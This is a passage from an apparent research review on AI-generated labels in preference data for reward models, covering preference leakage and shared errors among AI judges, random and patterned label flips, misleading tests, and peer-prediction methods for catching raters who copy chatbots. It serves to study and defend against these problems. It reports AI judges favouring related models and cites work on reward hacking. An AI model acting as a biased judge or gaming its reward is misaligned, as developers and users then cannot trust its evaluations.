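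AI labels alone also passed on some of the preference. In one test, the teachers only chose between pairs of existing responses. Students trained on those choices scored 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students trained on the teachers' own text.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage relative to each other, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7% for two students. Either model could still be biased, because the score compares only the two judges and would also be near zero if they had the same preferences and people did not share them. Li and colleagues separately compared the judge's choices with human labels on pairs that included an answer from a model trained on GPT-4's output. Mistakes in favour of that model were 17.8 points more common than mistakes against it.

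All the judges in the main experiment date from 2024. The same thing could happen in preference data when a rater copies the judgment of a chatbot whose output was used to train one of the models being compared. Developers rarely disclose where their training text came from, so outsiders would struggle to tell when this applies.

### Repeated answers and personas

People don't always repeat their own judgments. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), a human annotator labelled the same texts several times and was less consistent than the language models. The comparison favours the models because months passed between the human's attempts and almost no time passed between the models' attempts. The result still fits the idea that a language model is more likely than a person to repeat its mistakes.

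Differences between people matter for preference data because they show how divided opinion is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a motto. People often disagreed about which answer was better. Reward models and AI judges, including GPT-4o, correlated less well with average human opinion on the pairs that divided people, and also on pairs of similar quality. Some of this drop is probably statistical, because when human averages are close together, a little noise can change their order and lower any judge's correlation with them.

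*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports that models labelling emotions reproduce people's labels but not the uncertainty in them.

Researchers dispute how strong the evidence is that AI-written answers resemble one another, and that evidence concerns wording, not ratings. *Artificial Hivemind* found that a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied that 20–32% of answers expressing different ideas also pass that mark because they respond to the same request. They still found some similarity beyond this, but *Artificial Hivemind* had no human answers for comparison.

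Researchers can assign one model different personas, such as a retired teacher or a young farmer, to get more varied ratings. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) cautions that models don't always reproduce the perspective of the group they are told to represent. It also points out that earlier work on annotation often compared a persona's answers with the group's average, which can hide a lack of variety. If half of a group rates a joke 1 out of 5 and the other half rates it 5, a persona that always answers 3 matches the average even though nobody in the group gave that rating. A proper test compares the whole spread of the persona's ratings with the group's.

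### Shared mistakes

Newer comparisons with people also show the correlated errors described earlier. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, the five best AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 among the judges and 0.28 between the judges and the annotators. A majority vote of the five matched human labels 68.2% of the time, slightly less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

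On 8.9% of comparisons, all five models gave the same verdict and the annotator gave a different one. In more than half of these, the models preferred one response and the annotator chose a tie. Each pair had only one human label, so some of these disagreements may be annotator errors. Having one or two more people label those pairs would show whether the models share a bias or the original label was careless.

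Using models from different companies may not help much. In this study, two judges from the same family agreed only slightly more than two from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share errors. On one set of questions, a Google model and a model from the company Writer that have no publicly known link gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

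*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. The test covered only 46 questions, and not all of its comparisons were statistically significant.

### Where models do as well as people

Human labels are an imperfect standard. The annotators in *PRIMEAPE* also chose the longer response more than half the time. Earlier research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that fake references and rich formatting sway people as well as AI judges. Lambert's textbook lists flattery among the biases that human raters pass on. Two trained researchers who judged 400 pairs for Awuni and colleagues agreed on only 66.5% of them.

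The strongest case for AI raters comes from tasks with written rules. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-coding tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a speech concerns taxes. They coded the texts themselves and gave the same instructions to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

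α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

On the seven tasks where people agreed more, agreement among the three human coders averaged 0.61. Every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with them. On the other seven tasks, agreement among the humans averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also agreed with the researchers more closely than 165 paid crowd workers did.

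People and models had trouble with the same texts. On the tasks where people agreed more, the models matched a given coder 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, and 66% when they didn't. Clearer instructions for one task raised human agreement from 0.27 to 0.64 and also improved the results of most of the recent models. Nakamura and colleagues therefore attribute much of the disagreement to unclear texts and rules, and argue against automatically preferring a human label when it conflicts with an AI's.

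This is good evidence for using AI on such tasks, although the human benchmark came from three doctoral students who wrote the paper. It applies less well to preferences, because no rule can settle whether a joke is funny, and a rater who dislikes it hasn't misread the instructions. In *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), people and an AI judge rated creative ideas, and two people agreed with each other more than the AI agreed with their average. On a scale similar to alpha, agreement between two people was 0.63 for originality and 0.77 for surprise, while the AI's agreement with their average was 0.47 for both.

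### Replacing one rater unnoticed

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, devised a formal test of whether a model can join a group of annotators without changing how well the group agrees. They calculated alpha, a measure of agreement, for a group of people. Then they replaced one person with GPT-4o mini, recalculated alpha, put the person back and did the same for the next one.

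To see how much alpha depends on the choice of items, they used bootstrapping, drawing 40 of the dataset's 100 items at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating every alpha 300 times. They based their margin, the largest change in alpha that would count as negligible, on the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people.

The researchers used two one-sided tests instead of an ordinary significance test, which might fail to find a difference just because there was too little data. One checks that the model doesn't lower alpha by more than the margin, and the other that it doesn't raise it by more than the margin. The model passes only if both p-values are below 0.05.

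| | MovieLens (film ratings) | PolitiFact (truth of political claims) |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one replaced by GPT-4o mini | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger p-value for GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Result for GPT-4o mini | Passed | Failed |

He and colleagues conclude that models can stand in for people more easily on matters of taste than on fact-checking. The PolitiFact result only weakly supports this, because GPT-4o mini barely changed alpha there either. The margin varied a lot between repetitions of the test, averaging 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030. When two human groups have almost the same alpha, the margin is close to zero and even another person could fail the test.

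The passing result on MovieLens also has weaknesses. The p-values depend on the number of bootstrap samples, which researchers can increase without collecting new ratings. With human agreement as low as 0.2, a new rater can pass without being very similar to any other rater.

Even if the model passed perfectly, this would not show that its individual judgments resemble a person's, because alpha measures how much raters disagree, not what they disagree about. Suppose a group's majority prefers the longer answer in 50 of 100 pairs. A person disagrees with the majority on 30 pairs, choosing the longer answer in 15 of them and the shorter in the other 15. A chatbot also disagrees on 30 pairs but chooses the longer answer in all of them. Both agree with the majority 70% of the time, but the person chooses the longer answer 50 times and the chatbot 80 times. If the longer answers appear equally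 often as A and B, replacing the person with the chatbot could still leave alpha unchanged.

The test also replaces only one person at a time, and a single rater's effect on alpha shrinks as the group grows. It doesn't show what happens when several raters copy the same chatbot. In a group of ten raters, the average agreement between any two might be 0.2. If five of them copy one chatbot that also agrees with the others at 0.2, then 10 of the 45 pairs agree perfectly, and the average rises to about 0.38. Comparing raters with one another could therefore reveal a chatbot that several of them copy, even if it would go unnoticed when only one does.

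## What happens to reward models trained on AI or altered labels

Reward models tolerate a good deal of random error in their labels, but errors concentrated on close comparisons can ruin them, and the usual accuracy tests may miss the damage. Results with AI labels are mixed. In the experiment closest to real contamination, adding AI labels to human votes did not help until the researchers worked out how much weight to give each label. The most direct test, which seems not to have been done yet, would replace 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels in a human dataset with a chatbot's choices, train a reward model on each mixture, and test it on new human judgments.

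### Flagged bots and Gemini labels among Arena's votes

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) came closest to that test in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, using votes from Arena, the site where visitors compare two models' answers. They mixed 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as bot or adversarial activity with 10,000 to 100,000 ordinary votes, so the flagged share ranged from 9% to 50%. They trained a small reward model on each mixture and measured its loss, the average Bradley–Terry penalty, on 547 other votes about specialist prompts. Lower loss is better, and a model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69.

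The flagged votes could harm the reward model, especially when they made up a large share of the mixture. It's hard to tell how much of this harm to expect from AI raters, because the mixtures with the largest flagged share also had the fewest ordinary votes, and the flags cover hostile people as well as bots. Votes from bots that Arena missed, probably those that vote most like people, would have stayed among the ordinary votes and perhaps the test votes.

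In another experiment, Gemini 3 Flash judged the pairs that Arena's visitors had voted on and chose the same response as the visitors 68% of the time. The team trained reward models on 45,000 human votes, on 110,000 Gemini labels for other pairs, and on both together. Training on the human votes alone gave the lowest loss, and training on the Gemini labels alone gave the highest. Adding the Gemini labels to the human votes more than tripled the data but did not lower the loss, so a developer who paid for them as human labels would have seen no improvement.

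Gemini's 68% agreement with Arena's votes doesn't explain this result by itself. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 60–70% between crowdworkers, so a second person might not have matched the votes much better. Gemini may have repeated the same mistakes across many pairs, as a rater with a fixed profile would.

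Gemini's labels may also have been too uniform. Suppose 68% of people prefer response A, and Gemini always picks it. A reward model trained on human votes would learn to predict 68%, for a loss of 0.63 on new votes. One trained on Gemini's labels might predict 95%, for a loss of 0.99. That is worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50%, even though it ranks the responses correctly.

The researchers then used 3,000 curated votes to learn a weight for each training label, based on whether it helped the reward model predict those votes. With these weights, the mixture of human and Gemini labels did better than either source alone. The Gemini labels therefore contained useful information about human preferences, but the reward model benefited from it only after the researchers used human votes to weight the labels. The weights also undid the harm from the flagged votes in almost all mixtures.

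Even in a dataset with no AI labels, human votes can be a poor guide if they come from the wrong people for the task. Driss and colleagues trained a reward model on all 155,577 ordinary votes and tested it on science, mathematics and coding pairs labeled by qualified annotators or by checks of mathematical correctness. The loss was 0.66, barely better than guessing.

### Human checks on AI labels

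In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined human and AI judgments on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. Language models had supplied many of the original labels.

People took part only in the first stage, where they checked a set of pairs. The team trained a reward model and looked for checked pairs that it got wrong. They then retrieved similar unchecked pairs and had several language models label them, with human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, the team trained another reward model on human-checked labels alone and used it to screen the remaining pairs. A pair's label had to agree with this model and with at least one other AI check.

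To see which steps mattered, the team ran variants of a single round and compared average scores on reward-model benchmarks. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points, and showing the language models similar human-checked examples added another 0.9 points.

Another comparison varied the help that human annotators received.

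| What annotators could use | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new annotation (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus AI-written notes and guidelines for each pair | 72.1 |
| The same, plus search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The gain from unaided annotation is too small to trust, because the sets of pairs used in this comparison already differed by up to 0.6 points. The much larger gain from the full protocol suggests that annotators can produce more useful labels with a chatbot's help if, as here, they remain responsible for the decision and aren't allowed to rely entirely on the chatbot. However, several of the benchmarks test factual or mathematical correctness, where search engines and AI assistants help most, so higher scores on them don't show that the labels capture people's tastes any better.

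In an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not produce a better model than the one the team had started with. But a model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times its size.

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) reported better results from simple mixing. It combined AI-generated preferences with HelpSteer2, a human-labelled dataset, in several proportions. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed high at every proportion and rose slightly overall. The choice of test may explain the difference from the Arena result. RewardBench covers safety and reasoning as well as chat, and many of its pairs have a clearly better answer, while Arena's votes depend more on what visitors like.

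Developers can also route each pair to a person or a model, as in the research that Lambert describes. *RLTHF* (2025) gives human annotators the pairs that are hard for a reward model. Its experiments used existing public datasets in place of new annotators. The researchers first reversed the labels that disagreed with a model's, 25% in one dataset and 20% in the other, and then treated the edited labels as the truth. Training on the edited labels gave better language models than training on the originals, so many of the reversals were probably corrections. But because the "human" answers came partly from a model, the experiments are weaker evidence about human judgment than they seem.

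### AI labels in place of human ones

In early work, Lee and colleagues evaluated language models at the end of training and found that AI labels worked about as well as human ones. Later studies of individual judgments were less favourable to AI. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared language models that had not been trained on the task with Bradley–Terry reward models trained on similar data, and found that the untrained models did 9–36% worse. Those untrained models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed.

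These findings are compatible. A reward model trained on one group's labels can learn that group's habits, such as how much detail the group expects in a summary. An outside chatbot has no access to those habits, but its more general standard for a good answer may still be enough to train a language model that people like. The chatbot is a worse substitute when the developer wants to know what a particular group prefers or how evenly the group's opinions are divided.

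Choosing the AI rater by its benchmark score doesn't guarantee better labels either. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) considered two sources of AI labels, a large language model acting as a judge and the 8-billion-parameter reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. The reward model scored higher on RewardBench 2, but in early experiments, language models fine-tuned on its labels were significantly worse, so the paper used the judge.

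### Labels flipped at random

Most experiments on bad labels don't involve AI raters at all. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard method: choose a fixed proportion of pairs at random and swap the preferred and rejected responses. If a fraction s of labels is flipped and a fraction p of people prefer response A, the share of labels favouring A becomes

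P = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p), so P − 0.5 = (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5).

Flipping 30% of labels therefore leaves 40% of A's lead over an even split. If 70% of people prefer A, P falls to 58% and the score gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.32. The order of the two responses doesn't change until half the labels are flipped. In theory, then, random flips should shrink the gaps between scores long before they affect accuracy.

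*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found this pattern in four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Four kinds of reward model kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy when 30% of labels were flipped. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the formula implies.

Those percentages overstate how well the models held up, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 95% of it leaves 66.5%. Keeping 79% leaves about 55%, which means the model has lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

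In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), on HH-RLHF with up to half of the labels flipped. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips and stayed above 61% at 30%. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much sooner. Wu estimated that it halved at 16% flips for DeBERTa and at 33% for Gemma.

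The formula puts the halving point at 25% for nearly even preferences and about 15% for pairs on which 95% of people agree. DeBERTa's result is within that range, but Gemma kept more of its signal than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that the model fits the labels perfectly, while Wu's models were trained on each pair only once and had to generalise across pairs. The models' halving points are also estimates from a curve fitted to five flip rates.

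Many individual rankings changed even though accuracy stayed stable. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. With 30% flipped, it ranked 20% differently. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points in the 10% case, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes probably reflect the randomness of training, since two models trained on the same clean labels would also disagree on some pairs.

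Flipping 30% of the labels at random raised the correlation between a response's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.29, even though the flips were unrelated to length. The theory doesn't predict this effect. Wu suggests that reward models rely more on superficial features as the labels become less informative. If so, raters who click at random could strengthen a reward model's existing preference for long answers.

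The datasets in these experiments were already noisy before any labels were altered. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and found that, on average, the models disagreed with about 25% of their own training labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used Cleanlab, a tool for finding doubtful labels, and flagged 39%. Wu's participants agreed with the HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time. These figures measure disagreement, and a disputed label may be a legitimate minority opinion. But if a quarter of the labels are wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random raises the share of wrong labels to 40%, so a stated flip rate can be well below the actual error rate.

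### Errors that follow a pattern

Human errors, like those of AI raters, can follow a pattern. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance that a label is flipped as depending on the content of the two responses. Wu tested one such pattern by flipping 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with the largest score gaps in one version and those with the smallest in the other.

Flipping the labels on clear pairs left most of the signal intact, but flipping them on close pairs nearly destroyed it in both models. DeBERTa's rankings changed on 23% of test pairs when the clear pairs were flipped and on 40% when the close ones were. If flipping had affected only similar pairs, about 30% would have changed each time. The errors on close pairs evidently spread to other comparisons, while correct labels elsewhere seem to have offset some of the effect of flipping the clear ones.

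This result raises concern about copied labels, because raters have the most reason to consult a chatbot when a comparison is difficult. Wu's test was harsher than copying a chatbot's labels, though, since he reversed every label in the chosen group, and a chatbot would agree with people on many of those pairs. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that flipping the labels that conflicted most with their reward models' scores could improve training. The two results are compatible if Wu's close pairs had nearly equal scores, rather than scores that strongly favored the rejected response.

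Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on only the most disputed fifth of HH-RLHF, with the labels unchanged, and it did worse than guessing on the validation set. Training on the next fifth produced accuracy of about 50%, as random labels would. Liu, Zeng and colleagues saw something similar when they reversed the discarded labels in their 40 million pairs and added those pairs back. The average benchmark score of their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Both groups had used reward models to help identify suspect labels, so part of the gain may come from training a new model to agree with the old ones.

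Systematic label errors can do less harm than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested both on graded labels, which record how strongly a rater prefers one response. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with the original labels and stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% at every level of systematic shift. It fell to 80.4% when 25% of the labels were random and to 53.2% when all of them were. This is probably because shifting a grade can turn "much better" into "slightly better" without changing which response wins. A rater who always favours longer answers makes a different kind of systematic error, because it is tied to length, a feature the reward model can learn.

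None of these experiments flipped labels towards longer answers at known rates, the obvious way to imitate a fixed profile. Driss and colleagues came across a related case by accident while testing several automatic methods for selecting the most useful tenth of the Arena votes. One method selected a tenth in which 81% of votes favoured the shorter response, compared with 40% in the full pool. The reward model trained on that tenth had a loss of 1.74 on the science, mathematics and coding pairs, far worse than guessing. Another method led to an equally high loss even though only 57% of the votes it selected favoured the shorter response, so length can't be the whole explanation.

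Large systematic errors can go unnoticed for months in a widely used dataset. Wu recounts that UltraFeedback, whose labels are openly AI-generated, once contained a scoring bug, which people found by inspecting the data by hand well after its release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### Tests that share the labels' faults

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs held back from the same dataset. If AI raters labelled some of the training pairs, they probably labelled some of the test pairs too, so a reward model can score higher on the test by copying the AI raters' preferences.

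Suppose that 80% of pairs are clear, with 90% of people and 95% of AI raters preferring response A. On the other 20%, which are close, 55% of people prefer A but AI raters choose it only 5% of the time. If AI raters supply a fifth of the labels, the mixture formula gives a majority for A on the clear pairs and for B on the close ones. A reward model trained on human labels alone ranks A first on both kinds of pair. The table shows how often each model would match three sets of test labels.

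| Training labels | New human labels | Labels from the mixed pool | An AI judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| Mixed pool | 81% | 84% | 95% |

The model trained on human judgments is two points better than the contaminated model on new human labels, but appears two points worse on labels from the mixed pool. If the developer uses an AI judge with the same preferences as the copied chatbot, the contaminated model appears to win easily. Comparing the mixed-pool result with the AI judge's would not reveal the error, because both favour the contaminated model. Preference leakage could widen the error if the judge is also related to one of the models that wrote the answers.

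Researchers already use AI judges to decide which human labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the HH-RLHF validation set as a stand-in for true human preferences. GPT-4's labels matched 96% of the human labels that best fit the scores from the team's reward models, and 16% of those that conflicted most with the scores. Some of the conflicting labels are obvious mistakes. In one pair, a user asks how to study efficiently, and the recorded preference is for "That's a tough one" over a detailed, sensible answer. But the same procedure would count a person's honest preference for a brief answer as noise if GPT-4 and the reward models all favored longer ones.

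Comparing a reward model with a cleaner reference model is useful only if the reference reflects human preferences. Wu tested reward models trained on altered labels with best-of-N selection, using them to choose from up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. He scored the choices with a reference model trained on the unaltered labels. When half of the training labels had been flipped, selection did no better than picking a response at random. This shows how far the altered-label models had moved from the reference model, but the reference model had itself learned from HH-RLHF's doubtful labels.

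The scores that the damaged reward models gave to the selected responses kept rising as the number of candidates grew, even when the responses were no better. This is inevitable because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight. A developer who watches only these scores will therefore see improvement regardless of what the reward model has learned.

Public benchmarks avoid testing on the developer's own pool, but they can mislead in other ways. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and seven newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their high scores were not independent.

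A large enough separate test set would settle the question, if its labels came from people supervised to make sure they don't consult a chatbot. In the example above, the two reward models disagree only on the close pairs, where people side with the better model 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 780 human labels on those pairs, or 3,900 on pairs chosen at random. Collecting labels only where the two models disagree is therefore much cheaper. The 547 test votes in the Arena experiment would probably have been too few to detect the difference.

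## Detecting AI raters from their ratings

You can't tell from a single choice between two responses whether a person or a chatbot made it, so detection depends on patterns across many choices. One method compares raters with one another after allowing for what a chatbot would have answered. In simulations on preference data, it ranked a random cheater as more suspicious than a random honest rater 85% of the time. That is accurate enough to help decide which labels to check, but a company that dismissed raters on this basis could easily accuse more honest raters than cheaters.

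### Why text detectors fail on choices

A detector for AI-written text usually analyses hundreds of words. A choice between A and B carries at most one bit of information, and a rating on a seven-point scale carries at most about 2.8 bits, so a single rating has no style to detect.

In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa and Longformer, two small language models that researchers use to detect AI text, to tell people's judgments from those of AI models. They tested these detectors on groups of four judgments from the same source. On HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compare two responses on a scale from −3 to 3, the better detector had an AUC of 0.66. Giving the detectors the responses as well as the judgments didn't help. A general-purpose language model, asked whether a person or an AI had made the judgments, did no better than guessing.

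The same two detectors were almost perfect, with AUCs above 0.99, when each judgment consisted of five scores, such as HelpSteer2's separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. People and models give different combinations of scores. A detector can learn these differences without the text of the response, whereas a single preference label contains no combination of scores to learn from.

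### Why agreement rewards copying

Without known correct answers, the obvious way to check raters is to compare them with one another. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, scores raters by how their answers relate statistically to their peers' answers. The simplest version is output agreement, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes as scoring a rater by how often they give the same answer as someone else.

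Long before chatbots, output agreement could score a rater who read nothing above an honest one. Suppose raters label comments as toxic or not, each honest rater flags 5% of them, and two honest raters agree 94% of the time. Someone who answers "not toxic" every time without reading the comments agrees with an honest rater 95% of the time and gets the better score.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) presented correlated agreement, a method that extended earlier work on yes-or-no questions. A rater gains a point for agreeing with a peer on the same question and loses a point if their answer matches the peer's answer to a different question. Answers to unrelated questions match only by chance, so this penalty removes chance agreement from the score.

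In the toxicity example, the lazy rater's answer matches an honest rater's answer to a different comment 95% of the time, for a score of 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. Two honest raters' answers to different comments match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so they score 0.94 − 0.905 = 0.035.

If a question has more than two possible answers, the method needs a rule for what counts as agreement. For each pair of answers i and j, it calculates

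Δ(i, j) = P(first rater says i and second says j) − P(first says i) × P(second says j)

and counts the pair as agreement if Δ is positive. "A is slightly better" and "A is clearly better" can therefore count as agreement if raters give them to the same question more often than chance predicts.

Shnayder and colleagues proved that no combination of strategies in equilibrium earns more than honest reporting, and that answering without looking at the question earns strictly less. But the proof assumes that raters learn about a question only by working on it. They acknowledge other researchers' objection that raters might earn more by coordinating on some unintended source of information.

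If two raters are scored by how often they agree on the same question minus how often they agree on different questions, raters who copy a chatbot can score higher than honest ones. Suppose the chatbot picks A for half of the questions. Two raters who copy it exactly agree 100% of the time on the same question and 50% on different ones, so they score 0.50. Two honest raters who also pick A half the time and agree on 70% of the questions score only 0.20.

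### Subtracting what the chatbot would have answered

Zhang and colleagues adapted correlated agreement so that the requester, meaning whoever commissioned the labels, consults a chatbot too. Their method is called conditioned correlated agreement:

1. The requester has a language model label all of the questions or a sample of them.
2. The requester sorts the questions by the model's answer, so that those it answered "A" form one group and those it answered "B" another.
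3. Within each group, the requester uses the rule above to work out which pairs of answers count as agreement.
4. For each question a rater answered, a program picks a random peer who also answered it. If they agree on this bonus question, the rater gains a point.
5. The program then picks a penalty question, one from the same group that the peer answered. If the rater's answer to the bonus question agrees with the peer's answer to the penalty question, the rater loses a point.
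6. The program averages the points within each group, then combines the averages, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the questions.

If Z is the requester's label, the expected score is

score = Σ P(Z = z) × (agreement on the same question − agreement across different questions),

where the sum runs over the model's possible answers z, and both agreement rates come from questions with that answer.

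Two people might each answer "A" on 60% of the questions that the model answered "A", and agree with each other on 70% of them. Their answers to different questions match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so they score 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18. Two raters who copy the model answer "A" on every question in this group. Their answers always match, both on the same question and on different questions, so they score 1 − 1 = 0.

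A copier paired with an honest person also scores 0, because the person says A 60% of the time whichever question the program picks. A random clicker scores 0 as well. A low score therefore means that peers don't confirm anything in the rater's answers beyond what the chatbot would have said. An honest person with unusual tastes can score low for the same reason, so a low score isn't specific evidence of AI use.

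A rater who copies on a random half of the questions and judges the rest honestly would score 0.09 against honest peers, so part-time copiers are harder to detect than full-time ones.

Scores also vary by chance. In this example, with one peer and one penalty question for each bonus question, the standard error is about 0.15 for a rater who has answered 20 questions and 0.05 for one who has answered 180. The method can't reliably separate honest people from copiers after only 20 questions. It also needs at least two labels on each question it uses, but many preference pairs have only one.

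### What the method assumes

The copiers in the example scored exactly 0 because they and the requester got identical answers from the model, but a model may answer differently when asked again. Suppose it always answers A on 80% of the questions in this group and is equally likely to answer A or B on the other 20%. Two copiers who ask it separately agree on 90% of the questions. They would agree on 82% by chance, so they score 0.08, which is still well below the honest pair's 0.18.

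A bigger problem arises when the requester consults a different chatbot from the one the copiers use. If the copiers' chatbot always gives the same answer to a given question, but says A on only 80% of the questions in the requester's A group, the two copiers agree on every question. The agreement expected by chance is 68%, so they score 0.32 and look more trustworthy than the honest pair.

Zhang and colleagues derived two guarantees. The stronger one covers every kind of cheating, up to a small error, but requires the requester's labels to account for nearly all of the relation between a copier's labels and the true answers, and between different copiers' labels. The weaker one covers only naive strategies, in which a rater judges some questions honestly and copies or guesses on the rest. It requires that, once the requester's labels are taken into account, two people's judgments are more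 closely related than two copiers' labels are, and more closely than a copier's labels are to a person's judgments.

To test these assumptions, they had five language models label every question three times. Two sets of labels stood in for copiers and the third for the requester. They measured the remaining relation between two sets by summing the absolute values of Δ within each group and averaging over groups. The two people in the example would have 0.36 on this measure, twice their score.

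The assumptions behind the stronger guarantee failed. Even when the copiers and the requester used the same model, accounting for the requester's labels reduced the relation between the copiers' labels but didn't eliminate it. The weaker assumption mostly held under these conditions. In 99 of 100 comparisons across four labelling tasks, two people's labels were more closely related than two copiers' labels.

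The exception was GPT-4 on preference data, where the remaining relation was 0.256 between two copiers and 0.225 between two people. Although this was only one failure in a hundred, it matters because GPT-4 was the most capable of the five models and the dataset was the only one of preferences.

The method still worked fairly well in that case, probably because copiers were a minority in the simulations. Most of a GPT-4 copier's peers weren't copying GPT-4, and the copier's labels were less closely related to people's judgments than people's judgments were to each other. If most raters on a project copied the same chatbot, the copiers could score higher than the honest workers.

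The failed assumptions also leave the method exposed to raters who blend their own view with the chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two raters choose one answer only if both their own judgment and the chatbot's favour it, and otherwise choose the other. With one choice of numbers, the blenders score higher (0.32) than two honest raters (0.28). The researchers consider such strategies complex and impractical, and more malicious than lazy. But a rater who forms a view, asks a chatbot and sometimes defers to it is also blending, and that seems an ordinary way to use a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues say that detecting arbitrary cheating may require checking many answers against the truth, which is hard when the question is what someone likes.

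The method also treats human judgment as the standard. If a model is much better than people at a task, the agreement that remains between people after the adjustment may come from a shared mistake, and the method would reward raters for making it.

### Results with simulated cheaters

The preference dataset contains 10,461 pairs of responses. Two ordinary labellers and two experts rated which response in each pair was better on a five-point scale, and the average labeller rated about 180 pairs. Nobody knows which of these workers used AI, so Zhang and colleagues treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters.

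Up to 20% of the labellers became AI copiers, who submitted a model's label for every question. Up to another 20% answered at random, in proportion to how common each answer was, and up to another 20% gave the dataset's most common answer 90% of the time. The researchers then measured how well each method separated all the cheaters from the original workers.

One of the methods they compared was the Dawid–Skene model, a standard tool since 1979 for combining labels from unreliable raters. It starts with a guess at the true answers, uses that guess to estimate how often each rater mistakes one answer for another, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time says A, and two who are right 60% of the time say B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so the model gives A a probability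 of 80% even though most of the raters said B.

This calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Raters who copy the same chatbot make the same mistakes, and if there are enough of them, the estimated truth moves towards the chatbot's answers and the copiers look reliable.

The table shows the mean AUC on the preference data for each model the simulated copiers used. "Agreement against the AI" counts two raters' agreement only when their shared answer differs from the requester's label.

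| Model copied | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Agreement against the AI | Dawid–Skene | Conditioned correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
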